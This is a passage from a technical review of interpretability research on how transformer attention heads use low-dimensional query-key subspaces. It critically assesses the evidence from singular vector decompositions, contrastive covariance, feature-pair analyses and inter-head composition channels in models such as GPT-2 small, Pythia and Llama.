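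The recurrence across IOI prompts is still weaker evidence than it looks, because the prompts are nearly identical. Every one ends in a preposition, and the two names appear in one of two orders. Any fixed matrix, even a random one, produces similar terms from similar inputs. The run on The Pile would be a better test of recurrence, but Franco and Crovella used it to compare the number of terms per firing and did not check whether a head used the same terms on unrelated passages.

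### How short a list chance would produce

A list of 20 terms out of 64 is long compared with the four or five that the rule would typically keep if the terms were random and their total were one standard deviation above zero. The random list gets longer as the total rises. None of the papers includes this calculation.

Take independent draws from a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. On average, the four largest of 64 are about 2.34, 1.96, 1.74 and 1.59. One standard deviation above zero is a total of 8, which raises each term by $8/64 = 0.125$ on average. The four largest then sum to

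$$2.46 + 2.08 + 1.87 + 1.71 \approx 8.1,$$

which is just enough to reach the total. The same method gives the list length for other totals:

| Total, in standard deviations above zero | Typical number of terms kept |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 4–5 |
| 2 | 9 |
| 3 | 14–15 |
| 4 | 20 |

Random terms would therefore almost never leave more than 20, since that requires a total more than four standard deviations above zero. So the finding that heads usually keep 20 or fewer is not evidence of structure.

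The lists of two or three terms are more interesting, because firing heads are selected for high scores. If a random head scored 20 key tokens independently and attended most to the one with the highest score, that score would average about 1.9 standard deviations above zero, and the rule would keep eight or nine terms. Two or three terms is well below that, but the six for head (8, 6) is only a little below. The 12 recurring pairs of head (9, 9) are weak evidence by themselves, because they were tallied over many firings.

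This comparison is rough because real scores for different key tokens are not independent. The bell curve also biases the comparison in favor of the hypothesis in one respect. Each term in an attention score is a product of two projections and a singular value. Products of random numbers have more extreme values than the numbers themselves, and unequal singular values add to the effect, so a random head's list would be shorter than the table suggests.

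The count is also unstable, since it can change even when the head is doing the same thing. For example, a head might have three terms of size 10 and 61 random background terms of typical size 1. The background sums to something like 8 or −8. If it sums to −8, the total is 22 and the rule keeps three terms. If it sums to 8, the total is 38 and the rule has to add four or five background terms to reach it, so it keeps seven or eight.

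### A measure of sparsity that does not depend on the total

Franco and colleagues also used a measure that neuroscientists had developed for the responses of nerve cells. For $n$ terms $v_1, \dots, v_n$, it is

$$S(v) = \frac{\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i |v_i|\right)^2}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i v_i^2}.$$

If $m$ of the $n$ terms have the same nonzero size and the rest are zero, $S(v)$ is $m/n$. With 64 terms, it is 1 if all are the same size, 0.047 if three are and the rest are zero, and about 0.016 if only one is nonzero. Lower values mean greater sparsity.

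Unlike the count, $S(v)$ ignores signs and does not depend on how many terms it takes to reach the total. It therefore avoids the problem in the table, where random lists get shorter because the total is small. It also includes strong negative terms, which the counting rule treats as noise.

Terms drawn at random from a normal distribution give $S(v) \approx 2/\pi \approx 0.64$. If each term is the product of two such numbers, which is closer to what a head computes, the value is only a little above 0.4. Unequal singular values would lower it further. A value of 0.35 would therefore be unremarkable for a random head with a few large singular values, even though it would look sparse compared with 0.64.

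The lowest possible values are not realistic either. The head with three terms of size 10 and a random background has an $S(v)$ of about 0.27, far above 0.047, because its 61 small terms still contribute to it. No single cutoff separates a sparse head from a random one, so a measured value needs a baseline from a comparable head.

### Pythia-160M during training

One such baseline is the same head before it has learned anything. The developers of the language model Pythia-160M released copies saved at many points in training, called checkpoints. Franco and colleagues gave 130 of these checkpoints the same IOI prompt, in which Simon and Andrew are working at a restaurant and Simon decides to give a basketball to someone. They then split up the relative attention of 12 heads that Tigges and colleagues had identified as part of the model's IOI circuit.

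Averaged over those heads, $S(v)$ fell during training, along a curve much like the toy model's. The number of singular vector pairs needed to rebuild the relative attention also fell, and was typically between one and four.

The fact that the list got shorter in Pythia is more informative than the final number. A head that has learned to attend to a token pair should have a larger relative attention for it than it did at the start. If the terms were random, a larger total relative to the size of the terms would mean a longer list, as the table shows.

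Individual heads differ from the average. Franco and colleagues show the decomposition of all 12 heads at the start and end of training, and some did not become strongly sparse. They suggest that those heads may involve more features. This is possible, but the decomposition alone cannot distinguish many features from a few that do not line up with the singular vectors.

### Why low rank does not explain it

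Kobayashi and colleagues showed that weight decay can leave a head with a few large singular values and many small ones. Such a head would have a few large terms for almost any input. The sparsity would then reflect the size of the weights and would be little evidence of what the head tests for.

Two findings count against this explanation. First, as mentioned earlier, the largest terms in Pythia often belong to small singular values. A pair of directions with a tenth of another pair's singular value contributes more only if the product of its two projections is more than ten times as large, so the two tokens must extend unusually far along those directions. Second, the 2024 results for GPT-2 small show that the large terms are not simply the ones with the largest singular values.

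The second finding is that the singular values alone do not explain the sparsity. As a control, Franco and colleagues randomly rotated the matrices of singular vectors, which changes the vectors' directions but leaves every singular value, and hence the rank, unchanged. With the rotated matrices, $S(v)$ no longer fell over training, and the individual decompositions they plotted no longer had a few dominant terms.

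This is the strongest evidence in the section because it also addresses the baseline problem. A rotated head still multiplies two projections by a singular value, and it keeps the original head's unequal singular values, so it includes both effects that make 0.64 too high a benchmark.

The control shows that the particular directions of a trained head's singular vectors matter, but not that those directions are features. A singular vector could line up with a direction in which activations are generally very large, which would also produce a dominant term that random rotation would destroy. Relative attention removes whatever all the key tokens share, but makes no similar correction for the query token.

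Randomly rotating the singular vectors also changes the head's scores, because it produces a different QK matrix that may not attend to the same token pair. This tests whether a head with the same strengths but arbitrary directions would look equally sparse. A complementary test would keep the scores fixed by rotating the head's queries and keys together, which changes their entries but not their dot product. Each rotation splits the same score into a different list of 64 products. Comparing these lists with the one from the singular vectors would show whether the singular vectors capture the head's actual score in unusually few products.

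### What the control covers

Franco and colleagues report the rotated comparison for $S(v)$ and for the plotted decompositions in Pythia. The counts of singular vector pairs, which are the more quotable results, have no such comparison:

| Result | Model and text | Compared with rotated vectors? |
|---|---|---|
| Usually 20 or fewer terms, often 2–3 | GPT-2 small, 256 IOI prompts | No |
| Small counts on general text | GPT-2 small, 256 passages from The Pile | No |
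| Small counts for relative attention | GPT-2 small, 128 IOI prompts | No |
| 1–4 terms for relative attention | Pythia-160M, one IOI prompt, 12 heads | No |
| Fall in $S(v)$ during training | Pythia-160M, one IOI prompt, 12 heads | Yes |

The third row comes from the same 2026 paper as the Pythia results. It repeats the GPT-2 count with relative attention instead of the raw score, on prompts with varied names, templates and objects. The counts differed between heads, but most were small.

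Rotation probably changes some of these counts, given what it does to $S(v)$. The size of the difference is unknown, and it could be modest for heads that keep six or more terms. The count is also awkward to apply to a rotated head, because if the head's relative attention for the token pair is zero or negative, the rule classifies all 64 terms as noise, leaving none to count.

The controlled result is also limited to one prompt, so the average describes how the 12 heads behave on that sentence, but not how much they vary between sentences. GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M do at least differ in architecture, since only Pythia uses rotary position encoding.

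### One-dimensional signals in the newest counts

The lowest numbers come from ACC++, the method that measures effects on the actual attention weight. Franco and colleagues applied it to GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B on two tasks, IOI and choosing a pronoun of the right gender. They also tested the two smaller models on completing a year so that it comes after an earlier one. In every combination of model and task tested, the most common kind of signal used one singular vector.

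These numbers are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because a signal is only part of an attention decision. ACC++ treats each earlier component's output along each singular vector as a separate candidate signal. It then removes candidates, starting with those that seem most important, until the attention weight drops below a threshold. Suppose a head attends to a token because six earlier components each wrote along a different singular vector. ACC++ could report six one-dimensional signals, while the older method would report one six-dimensional subspace.

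The two methods also stop at different points. The older rule keeps enough terms to account for the whole score or the whole relative attention, whereas ACC++ stops once it has removed enough to bring the attention weight below the threshold. This is a sensible way to find what the attention depended on, but it can miss other directions that contributed. The result shows that individual components often communicate with a head along a single direction, though the head's decision may depend on more than one.

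### Which cases the counts leave out

The 2024 rule that a head must put more than half its attention on one token selects for strong preferences. In a text of 20 tokens, if the other 19 have equal scores, a key token must score about 24 points higher than each of them, before the division by $\sqrt{64}$, to get half the attention. Heads that spread their attention over several tokens never qualify. Franco and Crovella see no obstacle in principle to decomposing those cases, but they expect the causes and functions to be harder to identify.

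ACC++ also includes weaker preferences. Its threshold on IOI prompts is 2.5 times an equal share, which is 12.5% in a text of 20 tokens. Under the same assumption about competitors, a lead of only 8 points is enough to reach it. The one-dimensional signals are therefore not confined to cases where a head puts nearly all its attention on one token, but the methods count different things, so their results don't allow a clean comparison between weak and strong preferences.

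In 2024, Franco and Crovella also left out attention to the first token, where heads normally put their weight when they aren't doing anything useful, so their counts omit a common state of the head. Their 2025 poster attributes this behavior in GPT-2 and Gemma-2 2B to what they call control signals. According to the later paper on singular vectors, some of these directions are nearly identical across several heads. So attention to the first token may also depend on few directions, but heads would share them as a way to stay inactive, not use them to test for the content of a particular text.

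The choice of heads also matters. The 12 heads in Pythia were chosen because they were already known to perform the IOI task. They are one previous-token head, three induction heads (which look for what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token), four name movers, three S-inhibition heads and one head that suppresses copying. They don't include a duplicate-token head, the type that used the broadest range of terms in GPT-2 small. An average over all 144 of Pythia's heads could be quite different. The run on The Pile partly addresses this problem for GPT-2 because it did not depend on the IOI task, but it still counted only firing heads.

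The counting rule leaves out strong negative terms, which can make a decision look simpler than it is. Suppose one term contributes 30, another contributes −12, and the others cancel out. The total is 18, so the rule keeps only the term of 30 and reports a count of one. But without the second term, the score would be 30, which would greatly change how much the head attends. Franco and Crovella think a few such terms generally matter, so a full list of directions could often be longer than the published counts, though still much shorter than 64.

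## Finding the tested subspaces from queries and keys

A short list of large terms shows that a head's attention depends on a few directions, but not what those directions are for. Researchers can also start by picking a property that might matter to a head, such as the category of an item in a list, and then look for it in the head's queries and keys. Lee and colleagues do this with contrastive covariance, which estimates how many dimensions, and which ones, the property takes up in a head.

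### Contrastive covariance step by step

The method works with the head's query vector $q$ and key vector $k$, not with the residual stream. The two are easy to connect. For a direction $u$ among the queries,

$$u^\top q = u^\top W_Q x = (W_Q^\top u)^\top x,$$

so a three-dimensional subspace of the queries corresponds to a subspace of at most three dimensions in the query token's vector. The same is true of keys. The procedure has five steps:

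1. Choose a feature that a query can ask for and a key can have, such as a color.
2. For each query, take one key that matches it in color and one that does not. Keep everything else about the two keys the same.
3. Multiply every entry of the query by every entry of the key, which gives the matrix $qk^\top$. Average this matrix over many matching pairs to get $C^+$, and over many non-matching pairs to get $C^-$.
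4. Subtract: $\Delta C = C^+ - C^-$.
5. Compute the singular value decomposition of $\Delta C$. The number of singular values needed to reach 99% of their total squared size is the estimated rank. The matching singular vectors span the feature's subspace, on the query side and on the key side.

To see why the subtraction works, take a head whose queries and keys have two entries. The first is 1 for red and −1 for blue, and the second is 1 for large and −1 for small. For a query $(a, b)$ and a key $(a', b')$,

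$$qk^\top = \begin{pmatrix} aa' & ab' \\ ba' & bb' \end{pmatrix}.$$

If color and size vary independently, $ab'$ and $ba'$ average to zero. The average of $bb'$ is the same whether or not the colors match, so it cancels. Only $aa'$ differs, since it is 1 for matching colors and −1 for different ones. The result is

$$\Delta C = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

which has rank 1 and points along the color entry on both sides.

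Now suppose that 80% of red objects are large, 80% of blue ones are small, and nobody controls for size. Then

$$\Delta C = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1.2 \\ 1.2 & 0.72 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The rank is still 1, but the direction is now $(1, 0.6)$, which is 31 degrees from the color direction. Properties are heavily correlated in ordinary text, so a low rank there does not guarantee that the direction represents only the chosen feature.

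A large singular value does not guarantee an effect on attention either. The diagonal entries of $qk^\top$ add up to the attention score, so the diagonal entries of $\Delta C$ add up to the average lead of matching keys over non-matching ones. In terms of the singular vectors of $\Delta C$, that lead is

$$\sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k^\top v_k.$$

If $u_k$ and $v_k$ are perpendicular, their term is zero no matter how large $\sigma_k$ is. So the decomposition finds directions in which queries and keys vary together, but showing that the head attends because of them takes an intervention. The estimated rank also depends slightly on the arbitrary coordinates of the queries and keys.

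### Small heads with known variables

Lee and colleagues first tried the method on heads for which they knew the right answer. Each input had 16 items, and each item's vector was the sum of two hidden variables, one of ten labels, and noise. A separate selector vector contained the two variables' values for one of the items, written in different directions from those in the items. The head had to attend to that item and report its label. Each hidden variable had up to 12 independent entries, which were either random signs or draws from a normal distribution, and the heads had a dimension of 8 or 16. The heads reached 99% accuracy, except those of dimension 8, which reached only about 85% when the entries were drawn from a normal distribution.

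The method recovered the sizes of both variables only when their combined size was smaller than the head's dimension. In those cases it also recovered the arrangement of their values. In one head of dimension 16, a variable with three random signs produced eight clusters at the corners of a cube, and queries and keys with the same signs fell into the same cluster.

For the intervention, the experimenters swapped the parts of the correct item's key and another item's key that lay in the recovered subspaces. Across 51,200 test inputs, swapping the parts for both variables moved all the attention to the other item. Swapping random subspaces of the same size moved much less. This control gets weaker as the two variables' subspaces take up more of the head's dimensions, because swapping nearly all of a key's dimensions has nearly the same effect as swapping the whole key, whichever dimensions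 are chosen.

### Superposition in query-key space

To find out what the heads were doing when the variables did not fit, Lee and colleagues wrote the score directly in terms of the hidden variables:

$$q^\top k = z_q^\top\, G\, z_k.$$

Here $z_q$ and $z_k$ list the entries of both variables for the selector and for an item, respectively, and $G$ gives how strongly each entry of $z_q$ interacts with each entry of $z_k$. In heads with enough dimensions, $G$ was large mainly along its diagonal for continuous variables, so each entry interacted mainly with its counterpart. Heads with too few dimensions put the two variables in superposition, so entries of one variable also interacted with entries of the other.

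A head can tolerate this because the correct item only has to outscore the others. Some interference is harmless if the lead is large enough, and softmax amplifies the lead.

Nobody knows the true dimension of a variable in a language model, so a recovered rank of 3 could mean a three-dimensional variable or a larger one that the head has compressed into three dimensions. Lee and colleagues leave open how often such compression happens in real models.

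The results for the heads with plenty of room were also surprising. The experiment defined two variables, but the diagonal pattern of $G$ shows that these heads treated each variable's entries as separate features, which was reasonable because the entries were independent of one another. The method found the right subspace for each variable, even though the heads did not use the variable as a single unit.

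### Lists of items in Llama 3.1-8B

The same procedure applies to language models, except that experimenters can no longer build the inputs from known parts. Lee and colleagues studied "filter heads" in Llama 3.1-8B, whose heads have a dimension of 128. Filter heads attend to the items in a list that belong to a requested category. They wrote 2,000 prompts and chose the three heads that attended most selectively to the right items. They took the query from the last token, the matching keys from items in the requested category, and the non-matching keys from the other items.

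For each of five categories (fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries), $\Delta C$ had rank 1. This is less informative than it sounds. All the queries that go into the matrix for fruit ask for fruit. If they are all close to one vector $\bar q$, then

$$\Delta C \approx \bar q\,(\bar k_{\text{fruit}} - \bar k_{\text{other}})^\top,$$

where the $\bar k$'s are average keys. A matrix of this form has rank 1 whatever the head does. The five directions together make a five-dimensional category subspace, but that number likewise comes from having chosen five categories.

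The interventions are better evidence. In 1,000 test prompts, the experimenters swapped the five coordinates between keys from different categories. This moved attention from one category's item to the other's, much more than swapping five random dimensions did. Not all of the attention moved, which suggests that the heads also use something outside the five directions. Random dimensions are a weak control, since five out of 128 contain only about 4% of a key's squared length on average. A stronger control would swap five directions that are unrelated to category but along which the keys vary just as much.

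### Which box is the jam in?

The second test was about binding, which is how a model keeps track of what goes with what. Each of 3,000 prompts described nine things in nine labeled boxes, such as a hat in box O and jam in box Z, and then asked which box one of them was in. A head could find the right box by order, since the jam and its box are both second in the list. It could also use identity, looking for the box that the text has associated with jam. Lee and colleagues looked for both methods in nine heads that attended to the correct box at least 30% of the time.

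To isolate order, they asked about the same thing in every prompt but shuffled its position. They took the matching keys from the boxes in the queried position. To isolate identity, they copied each prompt with one object changed, for example replacing the jam with a pen, and compared the same box's keys in the two versions.

Order usually took two or three dimensions. Nine positions could have needed as many as eight, so this is a finding about the heads, unlike the result for categories. One of the dimensions may still be about identity, because if every prompt asks about the jam, the matching box is also always the jam's box. The interventions guard against this because they involved things that weren't used to find the order subspace.

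Identity usually took nine or ten dimensions. That number leveled off as the experimenters included more things, so it doesn't simply reflect how many things were in the prompts.

Swapping either subspace between the keys of two boxes moved some of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping random subspaces of the same sizes had a negligible effect. So about a dozen of the 128 dimensions, split between two separate tests, account for most of this choice. The researchers ran the same kinds of interventions on filter heads and binding heads in Qwen 3-4B.

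They also split up the attention score itself. They projected the query onto the order subspace, projected what was left onto the identity subspace, and kept the remainder:

$$q = q_{\text{order}} + q_{\text{identity}} + q_{\text{rest}}.$$

The dot product of each part with a key gives its share of the score. If the first two subspaces overlap, the overlap is counted as part of the one removed first. In the researchers' example prompt, identity contributed more than order, and part of the score belonged to neither. The split also exposed mistakes that the final attention weights could hide, because the order part added somewhat to the score of one wrong box and the identity part to that of another. The researchers do not report an average for the unexplained share, so we can't tell from this result how fully the two features explain the scores.

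### The letter heads in Chinchilla

Before contrastive covariance, reducing queries and keys to a few dimensions had already given an early sign that large models might use small subspaces too. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz et al., 2023) studied how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind, answers multiple-choice questions. It found "correct letter" heads, which attend from the last token to the letter (A, B, C or D) in front of the right answer.

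They collected queries and keys from 1,024 prompts and split each into its average and its deviation from that average:

$$q \cdot k = \bar q \cdot \bar k + q_\delta \cdot \bar k + \bar q \cdot k_\delta + q_\delta \cdot k_\delta.$$

The two terms with the average key $\bar k$ are the same for all four letters, so they cannot affect the choice between them. Of the other two terms, only $q_\delta \cdot k_\delta$ carried much information about the correct answer. In a singular value decomposition of the deviations, three directions captured about 65–80% of their variance.

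The researchers computed attention patterns from queries and keys reduced to only those three directions and inserted the patterns into the model. The effect on the model's loss was the same as with the full vectors. In the three-dimensional space, the keys for the four letters were at the corners of a tetrahedron, and the queries for each correct answer pointed toward the matching key.

The subspace has three dimensions largely because there are four letters, and four points whose average is zero always fit into three dimensions. The remaining 20–35% of the variance turned out not to matter, which the number of letters did not guarantee. The three dimensions explain only how a head chooses among the letters. Lieberum and colleagues suspected that the average query, which they had subtracted, contained a more basic test for whether a token is an answer label at all.

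They guessed that the subspace represented an item's place in a list, such as "second item", and tested this by changing the prompts. Changing the punctuation between answers or dropping the introductory sentence made no significant difference. With random letters in place of A to D, the reduced attention recovered only a third to a half of the loss. The queries and keys still pointed in roughly the same directions but did not extend as far along them. With the numbers 1 to 4, Chinchilla did the task poorly, and these heads did not seem to contribute.

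So the subspace partly represents position in a list and partly the particular letters A, B, C and D. Testing only the original format would have given no reason to doubt the simpler description.

### From a belief-tracking subspace to the heads that read it

In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) started from the residual stream and then looked for the attention heads. They gave Llama-3-70B short stories and asked what a character believes a container holds. In one story, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee.

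In their account, the model marks each drink as the first or second in the story. When the answer is coffee, the last token's vector contains the mark for "second drink" from about layer 34, before it contains anything about coffee. Between layers 52 and 56, attention heads match this mark with the same mark on the word "coffee" and copy the word to the last token. In this report's terms, the last token's copy of the mark would lie in a query-side tested subspace, and the copy on "coffee" would lie in a key-side one.

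To find the mark's subspace, the researchers computed the singular vectors of activations from 500 stories. They then trained a mask to select a small set of these vectors, so that replacing the activation's component along them with its value from another story would change the answer as the account predicted.

In one pair of stories, the correct answers were "coffee" and "tea". The tea story's answer was its first drink, so putting its order mark into the coffee story should make the model answer "beer", the first drink there. The replacement had this effect across layers 34–52, so it had not simply carried over the other story's answer. This is good evidence that the vector contains a mark for order. However, a search that rewards any subspace with the right effect can also find one that the model doesn't normally use, a problem known as the subspace-patching illusion.

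Prakash and colleagues then measured how strongly each head's query weights overlap with this subspace. Heads in later layers overlapped most, as expected if those heads read the mark. But this measurement compares weights without intervening on the heads, and it doesn't show whether their key weights read the matching mark on the drink.

On BigToM, another set of stories about beliefs, the model again seemed to use marks for order in similar layers, but the subspaces containing them were significantly different. This resembles the failure described earlier, in which a feature's direction varies with the kind of text. The experiments do not show whether the same head reads the marks in both sets of stories. If it does, its tested subspace has to cover both versions. If different heads read them, each could still have a small subspace of its own.

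### Scores as sums over pairs of dictionary features

Researchers can use sparse autoencoders to look for features without naming them in advance. Kamath and colleagues did this in the analysis of "Aunt Mary Sue" described earlier. They split the attention score into terms for pairs of features, terms for a constant, and terms for whatever the autoencoder fails to capture. The terms add up exactly to the score, but those for the uncaptured part have no interpretation.

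For a given head, the strength of the interaction between two features depends only on the weights and the dictionary. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) points out that one can therefore compute it once for every pair, using a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) interprets such interactions as rules, in which a feature at one position and another feature earlier in the text make some output more or less likely.

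Kamath and colleagues tested some of the pairs by intervention. In the prompt about Aunt Sally, they removed the features for "name of an aunt or uncle" from the word "Sally", but only in the keys of a selected 3–10% of heads. Claude 3.5 Haiku then stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested common names for aunts instead. When they froze the attention of all other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many heads to get this effect, which suggests that later heads normally compensate for the change.

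The model uses a more complicated test when asked whether the color of a banana is yellow. Some heads have scores that rise when the query token contains a "yellow" feature and the key token contains a "banana" feature. A second group of heads responds to a mismatch, such as "red" with "banana". Strengthening a "red" feature and weakening a "yellow" one in the queries of these heads changed the model's answer from "Yes" to "No".

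A list of feature pairs does not by itself identify a subspace, and its length is an unreliable guide to the subspace's dimension. A dictionary may contain many similar features, so that a single direction in a head appears as dozens of large terms. Features that are nearly perpendicular in the residual stream can also become similar after the head's weights transform them.

### Chosen features and the head's own units

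Such merging occurs in practice. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) examined a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that earlier work had linked to multiple-choice questions. On those questions, the head attends to whatever carries a "correct answer" feature. But none of the texts that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. The head also helped classify sentiment and track speakers in a dialogue, using entirely different features for each task. Its key weights mapped many of these features close together, as though the head tested for something like "content the model has marked as relevant".

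If a researcher applied contrastive covariance to this head with "correct answer" as the feature, they could well find a low-dimensional subspace, and swapping coordinates in it could well move attention. Both results would be sound, but "correct answer" would be too narrow a name for the feature. The mixed results with random letters in Chinchilla could have a similar cause.

The opposite mistake is to assume that one of a head's jobs is its only job. Researchers first studied another head in the same model for its role in measuring the length of a line, but it also connects the two halves of a year such as 1776 and the pieces of long words. The head attended strongly for the years 1000 to 1986 but not for later ones, a limit that neither its attention patterns nor its feature pairs had revealed.

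A chosen feature can therefore show that a head's attention depends on some property and that a few dimensions are enough to carry it on the texts in question, but not that the head has a separate unit for that property or that those dimensions do nothing else. This is still useful support for Franco and Crovella's original claim, which is about subspaces, and it comes from models much larger than GPT-2 small. It doesn't test the later claim that features match individual singular vectors of the QK matrix. Lee and colleagues could have tested that claim by mapping the subspaces for order and identity back into the residual stream and comparing them with those singular vectors, but they did not.

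Attempts to find a head's units without choosing a feature have had mixed success. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained encoders to rebuild a head's attention from pairs of features, with each query feature interacting only with its own key feature. This should have worked if heads ran a modest number of separate one-dimensional tests, but the encoders did not reproduce the attention patterns accurately with few features active at a time. About a thousand features for repeating earlier text accounted for nearly all of the encoders' performance, and adding more features didn't help. The researchers suspect that one dimension per feature is too few, though they could not rule out a problem with the training. Luger and colleagues still consider it an open question whether most such units need only two to six dimensions or some need nearly as many as the head has.

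The units may not fit inside single heads either. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) splits the weights of a small language model into rank-one pieces, trained so that only a few matter for any one input. Unlike singular vectors, the pieces don't have to be perpendicular, and there can be more of them than the matrix has dimensions. One query piece responds to some forms of the verb "to be" and interacts with two particular key pieces. With one of them, it detects the word "it" followed by such a verb. This is the kind of paired test that Franco and Crovella describe, and the method found it without anyone specifying it in advance. But the pieces typically extend across several heads, so analyzing one head at a time, whether by singular vectors or by contrastive covariance, would capture only part of each test.

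## Tracing which earlier components write into the tested subspaces

A head can test only for what its inputs contain. If name mover (9, 9) tests for a low-dimensional subspace in the last token's vector, some earlier components must have written into that subspace, and we should be able to identify them.

### Channels visible in the weights

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, looked for such connections in the weights of GPT-2 small. What a head writes depends on its OV matrix, the product of its value and output weights, which turns an attended token's vector into an addition to the residual stream. A later head can use that addition in its queries, its keys or its values. Elhage and colleagues had proposed a composition score for the strength of the link between an earlier matrix $W_1$ and a later matrix $W_2$:

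$$\text{score} = \frac{\|W_2W_1\|}{\|W_2\|\,\|W_1\|},$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ is the Frobenius norm.

This score was too noisy to be useful for whole heads. Pairs of heads that Wang and colleagues had shown to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs. Merullo and colleagues therefore used the singular value decomposition to split each OV matrix into 64 rank-one pieces, each of which can write along only one direction, and scored the pieces separately. One piece of S-inhibition head (8, 6) scored five standard deviations above the average piece when paired with the QK matrix of (9, 9). Each of the other S-inhibition heads also had one dominant piece.

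For a piece that writes along the unit vector $w$ into the query token, the score simplifies to

$$\frac{\|\Omega^\top w\|}{\|\Omega\|} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_k \sigma_k^2\,(u_k^\top w)^2}{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}},$$

where $\Omega$ is the later head's QK matrix. A random direction in 768 dimensions scores about 0.036. A high score means that the later head is unusually sensitive to $w$, but $w$ could still be a mixture of many of its singular vectors. The finding is therefore that the S-inhibition heads write to (9, 9) along few directions. It doesn't establish how many of its own singular vectors (9, 9) uses to read them.

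Some links were wider. Duplicate-token head (3, 0) passes information to the S-inhibition heads along two directions, although this link affects what those heads copy, not where they attend. Previous-token head (4, 11) writes into the keys of induction head (5, 5), and no single piece of that link stood out.

To test the channels, Merullo and colleagues deleted one piece at a time and measured how much more attention weight head (9, 9) still put on the indirect object than on the subject. Deleting the highest-scoring piece usually lowered this difference by 7–14%, although it had little effect in head (7, 3). They also tried keeping only one piece in each S-inhibition head. The average difference fell from 0.7 to 0.3 when they kept the highest-scoring pieces, and to 0.04 when they kept the pieces with the largest singular values. So what a head writes most strongly is not necessarily what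 a later head reads.

They then replaced the whole output of S-inhibition head (8, 10) with a multiple of its channel direction. A positive multiple made (9, 9) attend less to the second name, and a negative one made it attend less to the first. The replacement contained nothing about the names in the prompt, so the signal must have been about position. The key tokens must therefore also contain information about which name came first, or (9, 9) would have nothing to compare the signal with.

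The weights also suggested an unfamiliar connection from head (8, 3) to head (9, 9), though weights don't show what information a connection carries on a particular text. When the researchers ran the model, (8, 3) attended from verbs to nouns that could plausibly be their objects. For example, it attended to "pork" more strongly from "eating" than from "drinking". But adding its output direction to the residual stream had inconsistent effects on (9, 9), so the function of the connection remains unclear.

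### A crowded space for list positions

On ordinary web text, the S-inhibition heads are most active in lists and other places where repetition would be a mistake. Merullo and colleagues therefore designed a task in which each prompt names several objects to buy, then gives the order of purchase for all but one of them, and the model has to supply the missing object. They wrote 250 prompts for each list length from 3 to 20.

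With more than two objects, moving along a single channel direction made the name mover attend to either the first or the last object, never those in between. The researchers then combined one direction from each of three S-inhibition heads and ran the full set of prompts at each point on a grid in the resulting three-dimensional subspace. Each region of the subspace shifted the name mover's attention to a different position in the list, and the regions for the middle positions formed wedges between those for the first and last. The wedges got thinner as the lists got longer, and began to break up at around nine or ten objects.

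This resembles the order marks in Llama models described earlier, but this subspace can also hold only a limited number of positions. Merullo and colleagues connect that limit to GPT-2's errors on long lists. When they moved the activations to the region for the correct object, accuracy rose from 64% to 86% with three objects. With eight objects, it reached about 51%, roughly what the unmodified model achieves with four.

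The gain with three objects suggests that crowding is only part of the problem. Three positions fit easily in the subspace, yet the unmodified model still got more than a third of the answers wrong, so it often fails to write the right position. The intervention required knowing the right answer, so it can test the mechanism but not repair the model. Larger models lose accuracy more slowly as lists get longer, but it is unknown whether they use a bigger version of the same subspace or something else.

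### A subspace shared by many heads

The missing channel between previous-token and induction heads is a problem for the idea of narrow communication, because these heads work together. Suppose a text contains A B C and later A B again. A previous-token head has written information about B into the vector for C. At the second B, an induction head attends to C because its vector contains that information, and copies C to the output. The previous-token head's output must therefore lie in the induction head's key-side tested subspace.

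In *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, Song, Xu and Zhong (2024) trained a small transformer with two layers and one head per layer to copy repeated sequences. At around step 2,000, it abruptly learned to copy sequences unlike those it had trained on. At the same time, the main directions that the first head wrote to came to match those that the second head read from.

One hypothesis is that many previous-token heads and induction heads in pretrained models share a single subspace, called a common bridge. If so, heads of the same type should be partly interchangeable. A test of this used an average of nine previous-token heads and seven induction heads per model. Shuffling the QK matrices among the induction heads only mildly changed the model's probability of copying correctly, while replacing them with QK matrices from random other heads greatly reduced it. Shuffling and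 replacing the OV matrices of the previous-token heads produced the same pattern.

For a second test, Song and colleagues estimated the bridge by stacking the induction heads' QK matrices and taking the strongest key-side directions. They used 50 dimensions for GPT-2 and a twentieth of the residual stream's dimensions for other models. They then edited a quarter of each model's heads. Copying accuracy fell sharply when the edit stopped those heads from reading the bridge from their key tokens, but only a little when it stopped them from reading anything except the bridge.

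Keeping only the bridge is the more informative of the two edits. Removing the directions an induction head reads most strongly would probably damage copying anyway, but it was far from certain that the other 93% of GPT-2's dimensions would be nearly unnecessary. Fifty dimensions is small for a group of seven heads, which could together read 448, but large for a single head, which can read at most 64. A channel this wide would also explain why Merullo and colleagues found no dominant rank-one piece for this pair of head types.

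### Singular vector tracing

Both of these studies began with heads whose roles were already known. Franco and Crovella wanted a procedure that could start from one attention decision and find the contributing heads by itself. Their 2024 method, singular vector tracing, uses the tested subspaces for that decision as a filter. If an earlier head added $o_i$ to the query token and $o_j$ to the key token, its contributions through the two tokens are

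$$\sum_{k \in S_{ij}} \sqrt{\sigma_k}\;u_k^\top o_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{k \in S_{ij}} \sqrt{\sigma_k}\;v_k^\top o_j,$$

where $S_{ij}$ is the set of large terms in the score. The square root divides each singular value equally between the two tokens. The method also scales each output by the factor that layer normalization applies to the token.

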